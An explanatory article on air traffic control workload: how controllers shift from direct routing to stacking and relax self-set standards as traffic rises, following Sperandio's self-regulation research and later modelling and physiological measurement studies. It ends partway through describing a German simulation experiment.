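# How air traffic controllers change their working methods as traffic load rises

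## What a controller does, and the difference between traffic load and workload

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, in the air and on the ground at airports, and keeps traffic moving in an orderly way. Controllers watch aircraft on radar screens or from tower windows and give pilots instructions by radio. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs most of the system. Its roughly 13,500 controllers, including trainees, handle about 45,000 flights a day from 313 facilities, according to the National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025). A controller may have a handful of aircraft in one hour and several times as many in the next, and psychologists have studied since the 1960s how the same person copes with both.

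### One arriving flight

An airliner flying to Chicago O'Hare spends most of the trip under en route controllers, who work in large radar facilities called centers, typically not located at airports. The FAA divides each center's airspace into blocks called sectors, and one controller or a small team is responsible for each. The radar controller talks to the pilots and keeps the aircraft apart. A second person, the radar associate, may sit alongside to telephone neighboring sectors and keep the flight data up to date, and a third may coordinate. Under the FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities*, the rules on who does what, a sector's tasks stay the same whether one, two or three people do them.

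The radar controller sees the airliner as a symbol on a radar display, with a small block of text beside it that gives its call sign, altitude and speed. The display is a flat map that shows height only as digits, so the controller has to imagine the third dimension. The controller usually also has a flight strip, a narrow slip of paper or its electronic equivalent, that lists the flight's planned route and the altitudes controllers have assigned to it.

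A controller's first duty is separation, which means keeping aircraft at least a set distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. Under FAA's *Radar Separation* rules, the horizontal minimum is five nautical miles (about nine kilometers) in most en route airspace. Under its *Altitude Assignment and Verification* rules, the vertical minimum is 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Controllers need to maintain only one of the two, so two airliners may cross the same point at the same moment if they are 1,000 feet apart vertically.

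As the aircraft nears O'Hare, the pilot needs a clearance to descend. A clearance is a controller's authorization to proceed in a stated way, such as on a given route or to a given altitude. According to the FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026), pilots may deviate from a clearance only in an emergency or after obtaining a new one, though they may request a different one and keep final authority over their aircraft. The pilot then repeats the clearance over the radio, which is called the readback. In an example from the FAA's *VFR Pattern ATC Readback Handout*, the controller says "Fly heading 090", which means due east, and a pilot with the call sign Cherokee 3AB answers "Heading 090, Cherokee 3AB". The FAA's rules on *Radio and Interphone Communications* require the controller to make sure the readback is correct, so the controller has to both speak and listen for each instruction.

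At the edge of the sector, the controller hands the flight off to the next controller, who accepts responsibility for it, and the pilot changes to that controller's radio frequency. This handoff happens several times on the way to the airport. If O'Hare cannot take the flight yet, perhaps because of a thunderstorm, a controller can order holding, which means the airliner flies a racetrack-shaped circuit over a fixed point until there is room. Several aircraft can hold over the same point at different altitudes. Holding gives the controller more time, but the controller still has to keep the waiting aircraft apart and remember to release each of them.

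Approach controllers take over roughly 20 to 50 miles from the airport and below about 17,000 feet, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Air Traffic Controllers*. Those who handle O'Hare traffic work in Elgin, Illinois, in a facility that also serves Chicago's other large airport, Midway. They assign headings, altitudes and speeds to bring arrivals from several directions into an orderly line for each runway. Near an airport, the minimum horizontal separation between aircraft usually falls to three miles. It is greater behind large aircraft because they leave turbulent air in their wake, and a small aircraft landing behind a heavy one may need six miles.

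The last handoff goes to the tower, where the local controller, who looks out of the window as well as at a display, clears the airliner to land. Once it has left the runway, a ground controller directs it along the taxiways toward the gate. Departing flights go through the same kinds of control in reverse, from ground and local control to a departure controller and then to a center.

### The mental work

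Someone watching a controller can see little of this work. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of human factors in air traffic control, describes five mental stages between an event in the airspace and the controller's action: selective attention, perception, awareness of the situation, planning and decision making, and carrying out the action. The controller then monitors the result, which starts the process again.

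Suppose the airliner for O'Hare is at 35,000 feet and its pilot asks to descend while another aircraft is crossing ahead at 30,000 feet. The controller first has to notice the second aircraft. Skilled controllers know where to look and when, and they very easily perceive what they expect. But people are poor at perceiving what they do not expect, which the National Research Council treated as a basic vulnerability. For example, a pilot may read back the wrong altitude. The controller can correct the error in a few words, but has to listen closely to every readback to catch it, and the great majority of readbacks are correct.

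Next the controller projects both flights forward. If the airliner descends at 2,000 feet per minute, it will be within 1,000 feet of the other aircraft's altitude between two and three minutes from now. The controller has to decide whether the two will be within five miles of each other during that minute, in which a jet covers seven or eight miles. Controllers normally judge this from the display, their knowledge of the aircraft types and routes, and their experience of similar crossings, rather than working it out on paper.

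The controller then plans a solution, which could be to stop the descent at 31,000 feet until the other aircraft has passed, turn one of the two, or ask one to slow down. In familiar situations, the controller recalls a procedure they have used many times. In unfamiliar ones, they may have to imagine the outcome of a possible instruction before giving it, which takes more effort.

Instructing means speaking to the pilot, checking the readback and recording the new altitude. The controller must then check that the flight levels off at 31,000 feet, and remember to let it continue down once the crossing traffic is clear. Psychologists call remembering to do something later prospective memory. Busy controllers rely on it heavily, and marks on flight strips serve as reminders. Under the FAA's *Flight Progress Strips* rules, controllers must put an X through an old altitude instead of erasing it,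 and write the new one beside it, so the earlier instruction stays legible. Electronic strips are slowly replacing paper ones, and the FAA's *Flight Plan 2026* includes installing them at 22 sites.

Controllers do not go through these stages in a fixed order. They may skip planning when the right action is obvious, and what they already understand affects where they look next. With a dozen aircraft in the sector, a controller may need to work out where one flight will be while another is due for an instruction and a third has just called in.

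All of this relies on what controllers call "the picture", their current understanding of where the aircraft are and what they will do next. At its fullest, it covers the present and future paths of every aircraft in the sector, the traffic about to enter, the weather, the state of the equipment, and what all of these mean for keeping aircraft apart. Much of it concerns positions that no aircraft has reached yet, so it is more than a memory of the radar display. MacKendrick, Atkinson and Kirwan, in *Understanding Controller Picture within ATM Environment*, observed that people in the field regard having the picture as a precondition for controlling traffic, although nobody fully understands what it consists of. Psychologists often study it as situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status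 into the near future.

The controller's picture of the traffic goes out of date as the aircraft move, and keeping it current takes attention even when the controller has nothing to say. This is one reason counts of radio calls or keystrokes can misrepresent how hard a controller is working.

### Traffic load and workload

The National Research Council noted that researchers have used "workload" to mean the demands of a task, the effort a person makes to meet them, the person's performance, bodily signs of strain, and the feeling of being busy. The first two meanings need separate names. Traffic load is the outside demand on a controller, which consists of how many aircraft there are and how they interact. Workload is the effort a particular controller makes to meet that demand using a particular working method. A working method, or strategy, is the way a controller carries out a task, including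 what information they consider and which instructions they give.

If ten aircraft at the same altitude in one sector follow a single route in the same direction at similar speeds, the controller has nine gaps to watch, one between each aircraft and the next. If the same ten aircraft fly on ten routes that all cross one another, any two of them might meet. That makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, each with its own crossing point, so the traffic load is much greater even though the number of aircraft is the same. Mogford, Guttman and colleagues (1995) made the general point in *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* that a given density of traffic can be easier or harder to handle depending on the structure of the sector.

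Workload also depends on the method a controller uses. With the ten crossing routes, one controller might estimate for every pair when each aircraft will reach the crossing point. Another might move the aircraft to ten different altitudes, 1,000 feet apart. The second controller has to issue up to nine clearances at the start, and some flights lose the altitude they wanted, but once the aircraft are all level, no two of them can conflict. The two controllers have the same traffic load but different workloads. In the model that Mogford and colleagues proposed, the quality of the equipment and differences between individuals also affect how much workload a given traffic situation produces. For example, a controller who transferred in last month may have to work out from scratch a crossing that a controller with years in the sector recognizes at a glance.

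A simple way to predict overload is to add up the time that all the tasks need and divide it by the time available. Engineers call this time-line analysis, and a result above 100 percent means overload. With invented numbers, suppose that each aircraft needs 40 seconds of the controller's time in every ten minutes for radio calls, record keeping and routine checks. Suppose also that each pair of aircraft that could conflict needs another 5 seconds. For *n* aircraft and *p* such pairs, the share of the ten minutes that the controller needs is

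(40*n* + 5*p*) / 600.

| Aircraft | Arrangement | Pairs to check | Seconds needed out of 600 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one route | 9 | 445 | 74% |
| 10 | all routes crossing | 45 | 625 | 104% |
| 20 | one route | 19 | 895 | 149% |
| 20 | all routes crossing | 190 | 1,750 | 292% |

Doubling the traffic on a single route roughly doubles the work. Doubling it on crossing routes nearly triples the work, because the number of aircraft pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of aircraft.

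This arithmetic doesn't account for people's ability to do some things at once. The National Research Council pointed out that a controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar display, but not while listening to another controller. So 104 percent may be quite manageable, but it is much harder to believe that overlap alone could make 149 percent manageable, let alone 292.

Managers can also bring in more people. Facilities open and close control positions during the day as traffic changes, and when the FAA is short of staff it limits the number of flights to what its controllers can handle safely, according to the National Academies. These measures help, but adding people has drawbacks. Smaller sectors require more handoffs and more coordination between neighbors, and past some point the extra coordination outweighs the relief. Each controller also handles an aircraft for a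 shorter time, which leaves less time to build a mental picture of the traffic. A surge can develop within minutes, and a colleague who comes to help has to understand the traffic before being of much use.

Controllers handle traffic peaks above the limit that this simple calculation gives. The calculation treats the 40 seconds and the 5 seconds as fixed however busy the controller becomes, so it leaves out self-regulation, in which controllers change their working method in response to their own workload.

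## Sperandio's finding that workload changes the working method

In the late 1960s, the French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio began publishing research on how controllers regulate their own workload. Specialists in human work at the time mostly tried to measure workload, and they treated it as a result of the traffic a controller handled. Sperandio argued that workload is also a cause, because controllers who find the work becoming too heavy change how they do it, and the new method then determines how heavy the work is. He set out the argument in a 1971 article, developed it in a doctoral thesis at the University of Paris V the next year, and reviewed the field studies in 1978.

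### Direct routes for four aircraft and a stack for eight

The 1971 study dealt with approach control, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge summarized it in *Problems in the Assessment of Mental Load* (1974). With four aircraft to handle, the controllers used direct routing, finding the shortest route to the runway for each aircraft. With eight, they used standard routing, sending the aircraft to a stacking point, where flights can hold, and from there along a standard approach to the runway. Bainbridge reports that the two methods were equally safe, but she doesn't say how safety was measured, how many controllers were studied, or at what number of aircraft between four and eight they switched methods.

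Later accounts disagree about whether these were approach or en route controllers. Bainbridge calls them approach controllers. Mogford and colleagues call them en route controllers, which is almost certainly a mistake, because finding routes to a runway is approach work and a French report that Sperandio published in the same year has "contrôle d'approche" (approach control) in its title. The mistake may have arisen because the study took place in an air traffic control center.

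Direct routing requires the controller to know a lot about each flight. Suppose a jet is 40 nautical miles from the runway by its shortest route and flies at 240 knots, or four miles a minute. A propeller aircraft is 30 miles out and flies at 180 knots, or three miles a minute. Both would reach the runway in ten minutes, although they look well spaced now. To see this, the controller has to know each aircraft's position, route and speed, and in practice also how quickly it can slow down and descend. The number of pairs to compare in this way rises from six with four aircraft to 28 with eight.

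Standard routing removes most of these comparisons. Aircraft in the stack are 1,000 feet apart in altitude, so the controller can ignore their speeds and headings while they hold. They all leave from the same point on the same path, usually lowest first, and the controller can space the landings by timing the departures from the stack. If the jet and the propeller aircraft leave two minutes apart and fly at the same speed, they will land about two minutes apart. But a flight that could have come straight in now flies extra miles and perhaps a few circuits of the holding pattern.

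Standard routing took less effort than direct routing, but Bainbridge notes that it required more verbal communication, though of a more routine kind. The controller has to send each aircraft to the stack, assign it an altitude, bring it down a step whenever a lower aircraft leaves, and then release it, mostly in the same words each time. Anyone who measured workload by counting radio calls would therefore wrongly conclude that the controllers had switched to the harder method.

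Findings by J. P. Krol, also from 1971, suggest why extra instructions need not be a burden. As Mogford and colleagues summarize them, controllers tended to report less workload when controlling an aircraft on the radar screen than when only monitoring one. Krol reasoned that a controller who has just given an instruction can predict where the aircraft will be for many seconds, but is less certain what the pilot will do when only watching.

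Sperandio also found that controllers took fewer variables into account as traffic rose. According to Mogford and colleagues, controllers considered each aircraft's performance, geographical information and flight levels (altitudes in hundreds of feet) in light traffic, but only the most critical data, the flight levels, in heavier traffic. Mogford and colleagues were wrong about the type of controller, so such details call for some caution, but this one fits the change of routing. Altitude keeps aircraft apart in a stack, and geography and performance matter much less once every flight follows the same path. The controller can therefore reasonably ignore them as long as nothing unusual happens. If a pilot suddenly has to leave the stack with engine trouble, a controller who has been following only altitudes will have more to find out.

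An earlier French study shows that one method can take more work than another even when the traffic is the same. In 1965, Jacques Leplat and André Bisseret examined how area controllers, who handle traffic between airports, used their flight strips to look for possible collisions. Some controllers grouped the strips by geographical area and others by flight level. Leplat and Bisseret calculated the minimum number of comparisons and decisions for each grouping and found that grouping by flight level needed fewer. It was also faster in an experiment, and controllers who used it seemed to foresee conflicts earlier.

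In a hypothetical geographical group of twelve level flights, there are 66 pairs to compare. If the flights are spread evenly over four flight levels, only the three at each level can conflict, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. Climbing and descending flights would add some more. The controllers in the study were all experienced and did the job adequately, so their use of the more laborious method was not a sign of incompetence. They had spare capacity and an easier method available if they needed it.

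### How workload acts on the method

In Sperandio's account, the choice of method depends on the controller's own characteristics, such as training, motivation, age and health, on how much the task requires, and on the controller's workload. Workload in turn depends on the method, which makes the relationship a loop:

1. More aircraft arrive. With the present method each of them costs a certain effort, so workload rises.
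2. The controller registers the rise, perhaps by falling behind with calls or having no time left to look ahead.
3. The controller changes to a method that costs less per aircraft, at least for the flights that have yet to arrive.
4. Workload falls back, or stops rising, although the traffic load is as high as before.

If traffic keeps growing, the loop repeats and the controller switches to an even more economical method, if one is available. The loop also runs in reverse. Bainbridge thought that people go back to less economical methods when demands are low, and she cited C. Northcote Parkinson, known for observing that work expands to fill the time available. A controller with three arrivals and nothing else to do may well plan each one in detail.

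In 1972 Sperandio drew this relationship as a graph, in which each change of method lets the controller handle more aircraft within the same workload. Bainbridge reprinted the graph but warned that it is a simplification, because in practice the use of the methods overlaps and there are no sudden jumps. Controllers also make many small adjustments within a method. Djokic (2014), in *Investigation into Air Traffic Complexity as a Driver of a Controller's Workload*, included Sperandio's 1971 version of the loop as a "closed-loop model" of mental workload.

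Field timings show that the time a task takes can vary. In another study from 1971, Soede, Coeterier and Stassen timed how an approach controller handled 134 flights. Mogford and colleagues report that the more the controller communicated with aircraft, the longer it took to transfer an aircraft to the tower's radio frequency. So some parts of the job get slower in heavy traffic, probably because they can wait. A calculation that assumes 40 seconds for every aircraft doesn't account for this.

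Bainbridge added that a method has to achieve what the traffic requires and take no more effort than the controller can give at that moment. Planning every approach individually may achieve what is required but take too much effort. The number of aircraft alone does not determine which method a controller will use, because the effort a controller can give varies. A tired controller at the end of a shift may need to stack six aircraft that the same person would have brought in directly that morning.

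According to Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, controllers adjust their methods to avoid sudden overload and to delay the point at which they can take no more. Sperandio also suggested that researchers could use these adjustments as an indirect measure of load, since controllers change their procedures progressively as load grows. This would be useful because a controller who regulates workload well may look and feel no busier with eight aircraft than with four.

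However, if researchers infer high workload when a controller starts using the stack, they cannot also use that change as evidence that high workload makes controllers use the stack. Testing the loop requires a separate measure of workload, such as the controller's own ratings or performance on a second task.

Researchers also knew little about the second step in the loop, in which the controller registers the rise. Bainbridge wrote that they knew next to nothing about the criteria people use to assess their situation and adapt to it, and that people may choose between methods unconsciously. She cited Frederic Bartlett's wartime research on fatigue, in which tired operators were unaware that their methods had changed and their performance had got worse. "Self-regulation" therefore need not be deliberate, and a controller might sincerely deny having changed anything.

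### Cheaper procedures and relaxed standards

Sperandio's 1978 hypothesis is that controllers reduce their workload in two ways. They make more use of procedures that take less effort, and they accept worse results by relaxing some of the quality standards they set for themselves. Sorting flight strips by altitude, for example, takes less effort because it finds the same conflicts with fewer comparisons. Bainbridge had seen operators relax their standards in her own research on controlling the power supply to steel-melting furnaces. They sometimes calculated a value exactly and sometimes just judged whether it was large, medium or small. Calculating took longer and put more strain on memory, but it gave a more accurate answer.

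Controllers can relax only their self-imposed standards in this way. They must keep to the separation minimum however busy the sector is, but there is a lot of room between barely meeting the rules and doing the job as well as possible. Bainbridge thought this was why air traffic control allows so many methods, since its chief criterion is safety and it does not matter how elegantly controllers meet it.

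Suppose the minimum spacing on final approach is three miles. A controller who takes pride in the work may space arrivals at just over three miles to land as many as possible, which requires frequent small corrections to speed and heading. Under pressure, the controller may settle for gaps of about five miles, which need fewer corrections. At 150 knots an aircraft covers five miles in two minutes, so the runway can now receive 30 flights an hour. The wider gaps cause almost no delay if only 20 flights are due each hour, but if 40 are due, the queue grows by ten aircraft every hour.

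Using the stack both reduces the controller's work and relaxes a standard, because the controller no longer aims to give every flight the shortest route. Mogford and colleagues write that Sperandio repeatedly found controllers sacrificing secondary objectives to maintain their main ones as traffic rose. In a later account of the research, from 1988, controllers drop criteria such as moving traffic quickly but keep safety. The National Research Council, citing a 1976 article by Sperandio, adds that controllers change their criteria for dealing individually with pilots' requests. A pilot who asks for a shortcut might get it with four aircraft in the sector but not with eight.

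The difference matters when judging whether self-regulation is harmless. If controllers only switched to procedures that gave the same result for less effort, nobody would lose by it, though it would be unclear why they didn't use those procedures all day. When they relax their standards, airlines and passengers lose time and aircraft burn more fuel. Sperandio's two routing methods may have been equally safe, but one was worse for the flights, and statistics on how often aircraft come too close together don't measure that kind of loss.

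### What a change of method buys

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much extra traffic a controller can take by changing methods, and how much flying time the change adds. An approach controller has 50 minutes available in each hour after other duties. An individually planned approach takes 4 minutes of the controller's time, spread over the flight's whole time in the sector. A standard approach via the stacking point takes 2.5 minutes of the controller's time, but the path is 16 miles longer, which adds 4 minutes of flying at 240 knots.

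If the controller plans every approach individually, the limit is 50 / 4 = 12.5, so 12 arrivals an hour. If every flight takes the standard path, it is 50 / 2.5 = 20. In between, the controller can mix the methods. With *n* arrivals, of which *x* get an individual plan, the work fits into the hour as long as

4*x* + 2.5(*n* − *x*) ≤ 50.

The table shows the largest number of individual plans that satisfies this condition.

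| Arrivals per hour | Individual plans | Standard approaches | Controller's minutes | Extra flying time, all flights together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0 min |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 48 | 0 min |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 16 min |
| 16 | 6 | 10 | 49 | 40 min |
| 18 | 3 | 15 | 49.5 | 60 min |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 80 min |

Between 12 and 20 arrivals, traffic grows by two-thirds but the controller's working time hardly changes, so a supervisor who looked only at how busy the controller was would see little difference. The mix of methods and the extra flying time do change. The change in methods fits Sperandio's idea of using them as an indirect measure of workload.

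Each flight that moves to the standard path saves the controller 1.5 minutes, but each additional arrival on that path takes 2.5 minutes. Once the hour is full, the controller has to move about 1.7 other flights (2.5 / 1.5) to the standard path to make room for a new one, so standard approaches increase much faster than traffic. When arrivals rise from 14 to 20, standard approaches rise by 16.

Each flight loses only 4 minutes, unless it also has to circle in the stack. The more serious loss is the controller's ability to reduce the work by changing methods. At 12 arrivals, a controller who gets into difficulty can still switch to standard approaches, which would cut the work from 48 minutes to 30. At 20 arrivals, the controller no longer has that option, and a twenty-first flight would raise the total to 52.5 minutes.

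In the table, the controller gives as many individual plans as time allows, but real controllers can leave themselves a margin. One who moves every flight to the standard path as soon as the thirteenth arrival appears needs 32.5 minutes instead of 49, which leaves 17.5 minutes spare for problems. However, all 13 flights then lose 4 minutes each, or 52 minutes in total, whereas the mixed plan would have put only two of them on the standard path.

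### Coeterier's experiment and a rival explanation

J. F. Coeterier published an experiment in the same year as Sperandio's article and in the same journal, *Ergonomics*. Sixteen approach controllers at Amsterdam airport had to put arriving aircraft into a landing sequence. Coeterier varied the number of aircraft from four to seven and used two simulated runways, one with plenty of room to maneuver and one in airspace restricted by three military airfields.

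According to Mogford and colleagues, the controllers' methods became more uniform for both runways as the number of aircraft rose, and were more uniform for the restricted runway at every level of traffic. The kinds of information they requested also became more consistent. With few aircraft and ample room, the controllers improvised more, and their methods varied partly with their personalities.

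This looks like Sperandio's result, since more traffic again led to more standardized work, but the explanation is different. When traffic is dense or space is tight, few solutions work, and controllers have to plan earlier to avoid conflicts. They may all do the same thing because they have few other options, rather than to save effort.

The comparison between the runways supports this explanation, because the number of aircraft was the same and only the room to maneuver differed. It isn't conclusive, since restricted airspace probably also makes the task harder, which would give a controller who wanted to save effort more reason to use a familiar plan. But the controllers' methods converged even though the displays were static. The traffic presumably did not move while they were thinking, which would have removed much of the time pressure they face at work.

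Workload could still have played a part, because sequencing seven aircraft takes more mental work than sequencing four, even without time pressure. Four aircraft can land in 24 orders and seven in 5,040. This increase is also a problem for the rival explanation that solutions become scarce as traffic rises. They would become scarce only if conflicts between aircraft ruled out nearly all the possible plans, which is plausible near the three military airfields but less clearly true of the open runway.

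Sperandio's controllers may also have changed methods partly because heavier traffic left them fewer solutions. Suppose eight aircraft arrive one minute apart and the runway can take one every two minutes. The last aircraft has to lose seven minutes, so it can't fly the shortest route at normal speed. The controller could still avoid using a stack by giving each aircraft its own combination of a longer path and a lower speed, but this would take more planning for each flight. Workload can therefore still explain why controllers with eight aircraft preferred the stack.

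Other parts of Sperandio's evidence are harder to explain by a lack of options. With more aircraft, the controllers used simpler and less repetitive messages, changed how they used memory, and divided the team's work differently. Restricted airspace forces none of these changes, although a crowded radio frequency might force shorter messages. Sperandio also noted that as traffic increased, experienced controllers changed to a more economical method earlier than inexperienced ones. If both groups had kept to direct routes until these became impossible, they should have changed at about the same point. However, the rival explanation could plausibly account for this difference if experienced controllers see sooner that the options are running out.

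Both explanations are probably partly right. The shortage of solutions is enough to explain Coeterier's experiment. In Sperandio's, it explains the delays and perhaps some of the routing, but saving effort better explains why so many aspects of the work changed together. A direct test would keep the traffic and the airspace the same and change only the workload, for example by giving the controller extra telephone calls to answer. If controllers then moved arrivals to the stack while direct routes were still open, a shortage of solutions could not be the reason.

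## Why the number of aircraft predicts workload poorly

Controllers who switch to an easier method as traffic grows change the workload that researchers are trying to measure. Measurements taken afterwards show only the combined effect of the traffic and the method. In the invented approach-control example, the controller moved every flight to the standard path when the thirteenth arrival appeared, which cut the work from 48 minutes of the hour to 32.5. A researcher who had only those two readings would wrongly conclude that the extra aircraft made the job about a third easier.

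Bainbridge saw that this breaks any simple link between demand and effort, and that workload may even fall as the controller gets more done.

Traffic still has a large effect on workload, which generally rises with the number of aircraft when averaged over many controllers. But the count is a much worse measure of how hard one controller is working at a given moment, which is what a supervisor needs to know when deciding whether to split a sector.

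### Putting the controller into the model

Loft, Sanderson and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling and Predicting Mental Workload in En Route Air Traffic Control*, reviewed how well features of the traffic, the airspace and the operating rules predict workload. They found a strong relationship between demand and workload, but concluded that it depends on how controllers select priorities, manage their mental resources and regulate their own performance. Their model therefore includes managing workload as part of the controller's job. Controllers use strategies that reduce the number of actions they take and the amount of information they process, and Loft and colleagues argued that a model of workload must include these strategies to be effective.

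A model that uses only the traffic predicts the same workload for two controllers with the same aircraft, even if one tries to grant every request for a shortcut and the other tells pilots to stay on their routes.

An open-loop model of workload uses only what planners know in advance, such as flight plans and sector layout. A closed-loop model also includes what the controller does and how that changes the traffic. Planners prefer open-loop models because they have to forecast workload before any controller has handled the traffic.

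An Australian experiment suggests a limit to how well the open-loop approach can predict workload. In *Investigating Sources of Mental Workload Using a High-Fidelity ATC Simulator*, Sanderson, Mooij and Neal (2007) had 21 professional controllers work three 30-minute segments and rate their workload from 1 to 10 every two minutes. A formula that Australia's air traffic service used to estimate task load explained 38 percent of the variance in the ratings. Adjusting the formula's weights to best fit the ratings raised this only to 40 percent, so poorly chosen weights accounted for little of the unexplained variance.

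Strategy can't explain all of the missing 60 percent. Some of it must be noise, and people use a ten-point scale differently. But the controllers also watched videos of their sessions and explained their ratings, which they attributed more to the traffic they expected than to the aircraft they were already talking to. A controller with six aircraft on the frequency and ten more on the way may already be clearing space for them. This work comes before the peak in the aircraft count and may make the peak easier.

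Researchers could instead count controllers' activities. Crutchfield and Rosenberg (2007), in *Predicting Subjective Workload Ratings*, fitted several models to experts' workload ratings of two simulated scenarios. The models that explained the ratings best included the number of activities weighted by their priority. This measure is also imperfect, since the controllers in Krol's 1971 research reported more workload when they were only monitoring an aircraft.

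In *A Cognitive Predictive Model of Air Traffic Controller's Mental States*, Cañas, López de Frutos and colleagues (2026) return to Sperandio's idea that researchers should analyze whole patterns of work, which they call operational modes, instead of single actions. They regard complexity as a property of how the controller processes the traffic. In their model, the controller picks a mode, monitors the effort it takes, and switches to another if performance slips or mental resources run low. They combine this with the psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of effort, in which people who face a harder task can also keep the same goal and try harder, so effort may rise while performance stays steady.

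### Ratings, bodily signs and changes of method

Since nobody can observe mental effort directly, researchers infer it from several kinds of evidence. The simplest kind is controllers' own ratings. With the Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), controllers rate their workload every few minutes while they work. On the five-point version, 1 means under-utilized, 3 comfortable and 5 excessive. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire that controllers fill in after a session, with six scales including mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

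People's ratings of their own workload are easy to collect, but they depend on what people notice, remember and are willing to admit. Radüntz, Mühlhausen and colleagues (2020), in *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment*, add that asking for a rating can change it, for instance by rousing someone who was bored.

Experienced controllers may also use only the bottom of the workload scale. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues tested 18 licensed Swedish controllers with almost 20 years of experience on average. The researchers scored the difficulty of three scenarios by adding up points for events such as conflicts and handoffs. In a check on one controller's sessions, the light scenario scored 142 points and the heavy one 538. Only about 20 percent of the ratings in the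 heavy scenario reached 4 on a ten-point scale.

On that scale, 1 to 3 means the controller can solve the situation without major disturbances, and 4 to 6 means that solving it requires measures that reduce capacity. A rating of 4 therefore partly reflects a change of method. The low ratings may mean that these controllers rarely needed such measures, or that they did not like to say so. Lemetti and colleagues thought long experience and the wish to look competent both contributed to the low ratings.

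Researchers can estimate workload from bodily signs without asking the controller. As mental work gets harder, pupils tend to widen and people blink less. An electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, typically shows stronger theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) and weaker alpha waves (8 to 12). Heart rate often rises. Most of these signs also change for other reasons, as pupils do with light, and some change faster than others.

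Radüntz and colleagues compared heart measures in two three-minute periods of simulated approach control, and the results depended heavily on the period. In the first, heart rate differed significantly between levels of traffic, but the balance between slow and fast variations in the heartbeat did not. In the second, which began about six minutes later, only the balance did. A researcher who looked at just one period would have concluded that one of the measures was useless.

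Software can combine many such signs. Lemetti and colleagues trained programs on eye and head movements, and the best distinguished high from lower workload with an F1 score of 0.87, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms. But the programs learned to reproduce the controllers' ratings, so if controllers underreport heavy workload, the programs will underestimate it. The researchers also trained and tested the programs on the same people, so the programs might be less accurate for a new controller.

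Performance is also a poor measure of workload, because controllers work to keep it steady. A sector with no separation losses may have a relaxed controller or one at the limit of their capacity. Sperandio proposed using changes in working method as an indirect measure. This is practical because existing radar and radio recordings already show many of these changes, for example in the routes that flights took.

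### COMETA and the eye-tracking experiment

Two experiments in Madrid used the same six scenarios. In each, 24 university students with no experience of air traffic control trained for about an hour and then handled either six or twelve aircraft in airspace of low, medium or high complexity. The simplest airspace had one route intersection and the most complex had nine. Each scenario lasted 16 minutes. The students rated their workload from 1 to 7 on the ISA scale every two minutes and completed the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire at the end.

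Ibáñez-Gijón, Travieso and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of COMETA model of mental workload in air traffic control*, used the scenarios to test COMETA, a model that gives each aircraft a complexity score and adds up the scores. The original version was open-loop. The new one recalculates conflicts every second from the aircraft's actual paths, so the controller's instructions affect the total. For each aircraft the score is

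1 + *F* + 4*C* + 2*E* + 2*N* − *R*,

where *F* stands for interactions between routes, *C* for conflicts, *E* for climbing or descending and *N* for flying off the standard routes. *R* is 0.5 if all the others are zero, and otherwise zero.

A level flight on a quiet standard route scores 0.5. An aircraft that is climbing (*E* = 0.10), off the standard routes (*N* = 0.15) and in the most severe kind of conflict (*C* = 0.3) scores 1 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.7, more than five times as much. If the controller resolves the conflict, the score falls to 1.5, but the number of aircraft stays the same.

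COMETA's scores correlated at 0.50 with the ISA ratings and 0.46 with the NASA-TLX, so they explained about a quarter of the variance in the ISA ratings and a fifth in the NASA-TLX. The number of mouse clicks rose with traffic, but its correlation with the ISA ratings was only 0.03. Some students evidently clicked a lot without feeling busy, which is another reason to distrust counts of activity as a measure of workload.

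The model registers the effects of an instruction on the traffic, but Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out changes in the controller's strategy. It can score a completed session, but to forecast one it would need to predict what the controller will do, which is the part Loft and colleagues said was missing.

Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, repeated the scenarios with an eye tracker. With twelve aircraft, the students rated their workload higher and blinked less, and their pupils were slightly wider, averaging 3.44 millimeters instead of 3.41. Pupil width varied between students by about ten times that difference, so a single reading is of little use without the same person's baseline.

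According to the article's abstract, blinks and pupil size accounted for up to 94 percent of the variance in workload, but this overstates the result. The figure appears to come from a correlation of −0.94 between blinks and ISA ratings, which would correspond to about 88 percent. The researchers calculated that correlation from the averages of six scenarios. A strong correlation is much easier to get from so few points, with the differences between people averaged out, than it was for COMETA, which was tested against individual sessions. Even if blinks are a good way to rank scenarios, they may be a poor way to tell whether one controller is overloaded.

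The eye tracker also showed that with twelve aircraft, the students looked less at the sheet of flight plans, which listed the speed and altitude each flight should have on leaving the sector. Navia and colleagues interpret this as a shift from correcting discrepancies before handoff toward avoiding conflicts. The students were beginners, so this is weak evidence about professionals, but the shift is the kind of adjustment Sperandio described.

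### Up to 55 arrivals an hour

A German experiment comes closer to testing whether workload levels off. In *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks* (2020), Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues had 21 people, mostly working controllers, manage simulated arrivals at rates of 25, 35, 45 and 55 an hour. Each person worked at every rate twice, in sessions of 20 to 25 minutes. In one of the two sessions, a pilot asked for priority after about 11 minutes because of a sick passenger. The participants gave ISA ratings every five minutes, and the researchers used the participants' theta and alpha brain waves to calculate a workload index from 0 to 100.

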